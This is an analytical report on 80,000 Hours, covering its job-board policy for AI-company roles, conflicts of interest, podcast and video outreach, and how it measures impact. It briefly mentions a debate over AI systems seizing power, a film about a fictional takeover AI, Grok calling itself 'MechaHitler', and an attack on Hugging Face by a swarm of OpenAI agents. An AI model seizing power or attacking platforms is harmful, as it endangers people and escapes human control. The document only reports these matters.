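Elizabeth, another commenter, thought the chance was tiny for safety jobs, because OpenAI is the most publicised AI company in the world and anyone who learns about its safety jobs only from 80,000 Hours is probably not the right person for them. Kaufman, who defended the board's general approach, wasn't convinced that such a listing would improve anyone's plans either. Raemon doubted that the difference in good done was even positive, arguing that OpenAI was good at moving competent people into capabilities work.

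Elizabeth made an exception for information security, because a security specialist might never think of applying to an AI company. Security work is also useful even if the employer is irresponsible. 80,000 Hours therefore has the most reason to list security jobs on its board, and less reason to list well-known alignment jobs than their importance suggests.

### Whether readers take a listing as approval

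Elizabeth expected a listing to influence mainly people who already knew about a job but were hesitating, because seeing it on the board would reassure them. Barnes replied that the board does not endorse any organisation. But the board's slogan described its jobs as "handpicked" to help users tackle the world's most pressing problems. Yonatan Cale, a forum user, said that effective altruists had long treated the board as a list of high-impact jobs despite the disclaimers. Linda Linsefors couldn't find the warning in late July 2024, almost three weeks after Barnes first reworded it.

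Recommending a role also involves some judgement of the company. As a commenter called Rebecca pointed out, the recommendation assumes that a new hire will get the resources to do the job, and the superalignment team reportedly did not get them.

Cotton-Barratt said he would view the existing approach more favorably if a survey found that fewer than 10% of users believed 80,000 Hours was more or less endorsing the employers. Nobody in the discussion produced such a survey. Without one, the critics' view is more plausible, because people visit a careers charity's job board to find out which jobs it thinks are good.

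### Whether to believe a job description

Raemon examined an OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher and thought there was a 60% chance it was for a capabilities job with token references to safety. Much of the work it described, such as writing fast training code and running experiments, could have served either safety or capabilities. Barnes looked at the team as well as the advertisement, and was comfortable with a team whose stated task was to make AI systems follow human intent even when people can no longer supervise them directly. Barnes was less sure about the Safety Systems team, where safety work might blend into product work, and said the job board already left out some OpenAI jobs that sounded safety-related.

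Barnes said it would count against listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research for about a year or changed its stated goal to focus less on safety. Outsiders can check both, so using these criteria is better than trusting the company. But a year is a long time for someone who has already taken the job, and a team can publish relevant papers that make little difference to how its employer builds models.

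The superalignment case also suggests that an accurate job description isn't enough. The team's members did work on controlling very capable AI, but they complained about a lack of support. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other ones. A careful job board would need to ask current and former staff what resources a team gets and what its members end up doing.

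### Who can resist the pressure

Raemon thought even effective altruists at the 99th percentile would lack the skill to keep their own judgement inside OpenAI, and that the few who had it rarely needed a job board. JackM thought the necessary skills were common in the movement. Neither had data, but 80,000 Hours' advice is closer to Raemon's view. The organisation says the people best suited to these companies have an excellent understanding of AI risk, are less influenced than average by incentives and social pressure, and can afford to leave.

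A job board can't check for any of this. High pay makes leaving harder. The *Opportunities Board*, a separate site run under the effective altruism name, advertised a $325,000 OpenAI job forecasting catastrophic risks. 80,000 Hours also aims its advice partly at students and recent graduates, who have less experience of resisting an employer. Kaufman said that if many of the board's users turned out to be newcomers who ignored disclaimers, he would put jobs that need careful thought behind an extra click. That seems sensible for alignment and policy roles at these companies, but less necessary for security engineers, whose work depends less on resisting the company's view of AI risk.

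### Whether safety staff can change a company

80,000 Hours cites Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy as an example of a company improving its industry. The policy tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and it seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within a year. But Anthropic's founders were running their own company, having left OpenAI in 2021 partly over differences about safety. Their success doesn't show that someone in a safety role can change the direction of a company that other people control.

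The record at OpenAI is less encouraging. Raemon counted two waves of departures by alignment staff, and several people in the second said they had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AGI approached. Raemon concluded that employees could do little to improve it. But those who leave are likely to be the most disappointed. Raemon also knew of someone who had left with more mixed feelings and respected a couple of people who had stayed.

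80,000 Hours itself doesn't promise applicants much influence. Its article on frontier AI companies warns that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will often make no difference and can backfire. The article says the chance to shape a company's culture or decisions is a bonus and probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there.

Jacob Coxon drew wide public attention when he announced on 9 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public interest in AI risk surged in the following days, though calls for a slowdown from AI companies' chief executives also contributed.

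Coxon had worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, so he had the kind of capabilities job that the board doesn't list. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, dismissed the resignation as part of an organised media campaign by someone who had feared AGI long before joining the industry. If Goertzel is right about those fears, Coxon kept them through jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, then left two months before his equity vested. That would make him a counterexample to the idea that employees inevitably absorb their company's views, though one person can't show how common such independence is.

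Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character and "constitution" of its Claude models (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led research on how much is at stake in transformative AI. Someone in a job like this helps decide directly how an AI system should behave, even if the company's leaders never change their minds about how fast to build.

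How much such work can achieve depends partly on how hard AI safety is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Anthropic has a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture. He thinks its approach looks promising if safety mainly requires operational excellence and people who care, but that things look grim for everyone if it requires much more. Someone who thinks it does require much more has much more reason to agree with Miller, because good work inside a company would then do little except make the company look responsible.

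### The charge of a conflict of interest

Some critics doubt that effective altruists can judge AI companies fairly. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too open to handing the future to AI. The article appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The IPO made many Anthropic employees very rich, and *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) objects that some of them are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement.

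80,000 Hours is connected to AI companies through its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. Amodei is Anthropic's president and owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses this in a footnote to its article on frontier companies, beside a link to Karnofsky's writing on what AI companies can do to reduce risks.

If the connection biased the board, the most likely sign would be lenient treatment of Anthropic, and there is little evidence of that. Anthropic has the most listings, but it may be hiring more people for these roles, and the same restriction applies to all three companies. OpenAI got the extra warning about HR practices because of how it treated departing staff, and Raemon, who opposed listing either company, also thought the case against Anthropic was less clear. Still, applicants can't consider a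 conflict they don't know about, and few will read the disclosure, which is in the third footnote of an article linked from a warning.

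## What the podcast, job board and advising achieve

A job listing does good only if it changes who ends up doing which work, and the same is largely true of an advising call or a podcast episode. 80,000 Hours has much better figures for the size of its audience than for changes of that kind. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours published these totals:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
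| Podcast interviews | 24 | 33 | 45 |
| Podcast listening hours | 128,881 | 275,194 | 374,880 |
| Website visits | 3,451,562 | 4,585,338 | 6,610,707 |
| Job board vacancies | 1,820 | 4,317 | 5,498 |
| Clicks on vacancies | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |
| Advising applications | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |

### The podcast

Rob Wiblin has hosted most episodes of the 80,000 Hours Podcast since it began in 2017. A typical episode is an interview with a specialist. Play Podcasts, a directory, listed 338 episodes by early June 2026, with a median length of two hours and twenty minutes. Luisa Rodriguez and Zershaaneh Qureshi later joined Wiblin, and by August 2026 the show had four hosts.

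In late 2024, 80,000 Hours began making its podcast interviews primarily for video. Listening time grew by 22% that year. Almost all of the growth came from YouTube, while the audience on Spotify and Apple stayed about the same size. By June 2025, YouTube supplied 64% of the time people spent on the show, and the yearly total was on track to reach 560,000 hours. 80,000 Hours warned that this growth might be less valuable than it looks, because people who find the show on YouTube may be less engaged.

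In late 2025, the team wrote in 80,000 Hours' *changes to the 80k podcast* that it expected about 80% of episodes to cover AI. In an episode from early 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange cited a test of troubleshooting hands-on laboratory work. AI models scored 45%, while leading virologists scored 22% even in their own specialisms. Experts had for years found it reassuring that making a biological weapon requires this kind of skill, which nobody can learn from a textbook. Moulange worries most about moderately skilled groups, who gain more from AI help than complete amateurs do.

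Later in 2026 the podcast held its first debate, on whether people should fear AI systems seizing power or a small group of humans using AI to seize it. Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, thought a takeover by AI was both more likely and worse. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought thought power grabs by humans were a comparable risk that deserves far more attention. Both favoured slowing AI down, but Davidson warned that a badly designed pause could let a president block every new model except one loyal to the president.

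Some long-standing listeners dislike the new focus. One told the team that he had recommended the show to dozens of people when it covered a wide range of topics, and to nobody since. Another asked for guests such as Yann LeCun and François Chollet, who doubt that today's methods lead to AGI, arguing that hosts who talk only to people who agree with them get worse at persuading anyone else. Wiblin replied that he had begun to worry about the show being narrow and repetitive, but that he didn't expect it to interest effective altruists as much as it once did, because its purpose had changed. The debate between Grace and Davidson only partly addresses the complaint, since both already took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously.

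### From career advice to politics

The new purpose is partly to influence decisions people make in the jobs they already have. In one monologue of autumn 2026, Wiblin asked staff at AI companies to check whether their current role was still the best use of their time. He argued that helping to make models more capable looked worse than before, especially if it enabled AI to improve itself sooner. In another, he called putting pressure on AI companies, from inside or outside, a legitimate and underrated career. 80,000 Hours therefore encourages people to investigate these companies and campaign against their failings, while also advertising safety roles at them.

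In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (25 November 2026) addressed people who weren't going to change jobs. He argued that most people in the US, Europe and Australia already find the pace of AI development dangerous, but don't yet care about it enough to frighten politicians. If it became a top priority, he thought, the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence, because only a few thousand people have the expertise and the work depends on enormous buildings at known locations, full of chips from a handful of factories. In his view China might agree to slow down too, after technical briefings, concessions or threats, and he mentioned sabotage as a last resort. He therefore asked readers to tell friends and colleagues about their fears, speak up on social media, and write to or visit their elected representatives.

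Wiblin acknowledges that turning public alarm into good law is the hard part of this plan. After the midterm elections, he pointed out in a monologue on the 80,000 Hours website that Congress needs 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a presidential veto, more than would now vote for tough AI rules. He expected a real slowdown to require another shock at least as big as that year's attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On that view, public pressure now is mostly a way to make sure politicians have workable proposals ready when the shock comes.

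British charities can do only limited political work. 80,000 Hours advertised in autumn 2026 for a senior lawyer who could advise it on, among other things, how much policy work it may take on.

### Films about AI risk

The video programme has reached far more people than the podcast. AI in Context, a YouTube channel hosted by Aric Floyd, launched in July 2025 with a 34-minute film about AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development. The film had nearly two million views within a week and 5.1 million by September. A second film, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had passed three million views by early 2026.

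The third film retells part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI, on the current path, will kill everyone. The book's fictional AI, Sable, has abilities that no existing model has, such as reasoning in raw numbers. 80,000 Hours made its version more like a scaled-up language model that reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. The team wanted to show that the danger doesn't require a major technical breakthrough.

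People spent more than twice as many hours on 80,000 Hours' material in the first part of 2025 as in all of 2024, mainly because of the films. A reader on the EA Forum had divided the organisation's spending by such hours and got $14.9 an hour for 2022 and $18.0 for 2024. The same calculation for 2025, with the films included, gives about $9 or less. This doesn't show that the organisation became twice as efficient, because the calculation counts an hour of YouTube the same as an hour spent planning a career, and it includes the cost of advising and the job board but not the hours people spend on them. When the films were new, 80,000 Hours hadn't yet decided how to measure whether they worked.

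### An expensive lesson about audience size

80,000 Hours has direct evidence that audience growth can be a poor guide to impact. It spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and sponsorship of YouTube creators. Newsletter subscribers rose from 279,037 at the end of 2022 to 562,535 at the end of 2024, and the campaigns generally met or beat expectations. In mid-2025, it analysed who the advertisements had brought in and found that the campaigns weren't attracting especially promising users cheaply enough. It cut back on both advertisements and sponsorships, and website visits fell.

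This counts in favour of its internal evaluation, since staff found an unwelcome result, published it and reduced the spending. But the review doesn't explain how they identified a promising user or what each one cost, so outsiders can't check the judgement or apply the same test to the films.

### The job board

By September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through the job board during 2024. The figure includes volunteer positions and grants as well as jobs. Set against the year's clicks, it gives:

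> 961,519 clicks ÷ 142 known placements ≈ 6,800 clicks per placement

The organisation thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times as high, because people report late or not at all. Three times as many placements would bring the ratio down to about 2,300.

Neither figure is a success rate. One job-seeker may click on fifty vacancies and apply for two, and other people click out of curiosity. The ratio also can't show whether a listing changed who got the job. A board with a much worse ratio could do more good if the few people it placed would not have applied otherwise.

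80,000 Hours reported in early 2026 that it had surveyed 91 employers and learned of around 181 new placements. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, about 20.8% of top candidates had come from the job board. Median satisfaction with the board as a source of applicants was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, though the board was also sending more weak candidates.

If this free job board really supplies one in five of the best applicants, it matters a great deal to these employers. But that share may be too high, because half the organisations gave no usable answer and those that value the board may have been more likely to reply. Asking applicants where they saw a job also doesn't show whether they would have found it elsewhere, as applicants to a company as well known as OpenAI probably would.

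### Advising and headhunting

In 2024 the advisers held roughly one call for every seven applications, compared with one for every three in 2020. Users rated the calls 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness on average, and the yearly average had not fallen below 5.88 since 2020. These ratings don't measure whether users went on to do anything different, or whether any change was for the better. The later careers of people who got a call are also weak evidence of the calls' effect, because advisers choose applicants who look likely to do well anyway.

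80,000 Hours tries more carefully to count the counterfactual placements from its headhunting, meaning hires that wouldn't have happened without its help. It ran the service from 2018 until January 2021, paused it because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective, and restarted it in 2023. From then until mid-2025 it carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements on which a search had some counterfactual effect, or about 5% of searches. A search used to take staff two to five hours, but by then automation could cut that to as little as five minutes, so even a low success rate might be worth the effort.

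The review describes 15 of the placements, from 2025, as cases where the role would probably have stayed empty without the search. Its evidence is that the employer wasn't considering the person and the person hadn't applied by another route. This is good evidence that the search changed who got the job, but not that the job would have stayed empty, since the employer might have hired somebody else. It also leaves out whatever good the new hire would have done without changing jobs.

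The service has since become busier. De Santis reported in August 2026 that it had helped to place more than 40 people since 2025, and had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the latest quarter. "Helped to place" is a looser test than the review's, so the 40 can't be compared with the review's 24 to show a trend. De Santis also disclosed that about half the people hired for these roles had never been in the organisation's database, so the software couldn't have suggested them, however well it ranks candidates.

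### Who went to the AI companies

None of these headline totals separates frontier AI companies from other employers. The review also breaks down job board placements by organisation, but readers can't tell from an employer's name whether someone took a safety or capabilities role, or moved from one to the other a year later.

The stories 80,000 Hours publishes about people's careers show which moves it presents as successes. Between 2023 and mid-2025, it added five people's stories to its site. Two are about Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, who are known for safety research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another is about Katie Hearsum, who chairs the board of the 80,000 Hours Foundation. The two researchers fit the organisation's policy of recommending only certain roles at AI companies, but it would be unlikely to publish the story of a reader who joined OpenAI to make its models better at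 coding.

Some critics think there are many such readers. In a 2024 discussion on the EA Forum, one of 80,000 Hours' largest donors between 2014 and 2018 said he often heard the view, which he didn't share, that it had done more than any other organisation to bring effective altruists into capabilities work. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that she worried a lot about its advice on AI companies and thought it could be wrong. If the critics are right, some placements did harm, and a total that counts every placement as a benefit overstates the good done. A breakdown by role would test the claim, ideally with a follow-up a few years later.

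### Who does the measuring

80,000 Hours says that thousands of people have changed careers because of its work, a claim that relies heavily on those people's own reports. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) estimated that the group had caused 14 significant changes of plan in 2011, 34 in 2012 and 59 in 2013, though staff couldn't tell how much coaching, online research or events had each contributed. The later *End of year update on plan changes* scored a small shift as 1 and a big one as 10. Staff learned of these changes through feedback forms, emails and a website survey that five to ten people filled in each week.

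People who credit the organisation with a good career have more reason to fill in such a form than people who drifted away. Respondents also have to guess what they would have done without the organisation, which is hard even if they try to be honest.

Surveys run by others avoid some of this. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved in effective altruism, more than named anything else. Asked what had most influenced their ability to do good, 34% named it, second to personal connections. In a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of people interested in work on global catastrophic risks, 45% of those significantly influenced by 80,000 Hours said the podcast was an important part of that influence. These results are strong evidence of influence within the movement. But the EA Survey reaches people already in the movement, so it misses anyone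 who took the advice and left. Open Philanthropy was also the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

The former donor objected that "influence is not impact" and illustrated this with two invented people. Alice gives part of her income to effective charities until 80,000 Hours persuades her that her career matters far more. She can't get any of the jobs it recommends, and ends up neither giving nor working in one of those jobs. Bob is useful in another cause but leaves it for a well-paid AI job that suits him less, and he can't say what good the job does. The donor had met more people like them in recent years, though he admitted that his circle might be unusual. Alice's outcome would not show up in advising ratings or placement counts, and Bob's might count as a success.

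A member of the survey team answered that 80,000 Hours also brings in supporters of other causes. In the survey from the end of 2022, 28.6% of the people 80,000 Hours had recruited gave global poverty the highest rating, almost exactly the same share as among all respondents. This makes it harder to argue that the organisation was useful only to people who put AI first. But the figures predate the 2025 refocus, and newer recruits may differ.

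The discussion followed a report on funding for effective altruist organisations, which a group of donors had commissioned from the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research. The centre concluded that community building might be a poor investment unless groups could produce cost-effectiveness analyses, checked by outsiders, that showed impact "and not just engagement". The centre interviewed donors and experts but didn't measure what happened to users of 80,000 Hours, so its report is more a survey of informed opinion than an evaluation.

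In 2014, 80,000 Hours acknowledged possible bias in its evidence and wanted to hand evaluation to outsiders and perhaps run a randomised trial. It still evaluates its impact in-house, according to its May 2026 strategy. Advising would be the easiest service to test, because the advising team already turns away thousands of applicants. If advisers chose among borderline applicants by lottery, they could compare the careers of people who got a call with those of similar people who didn't.
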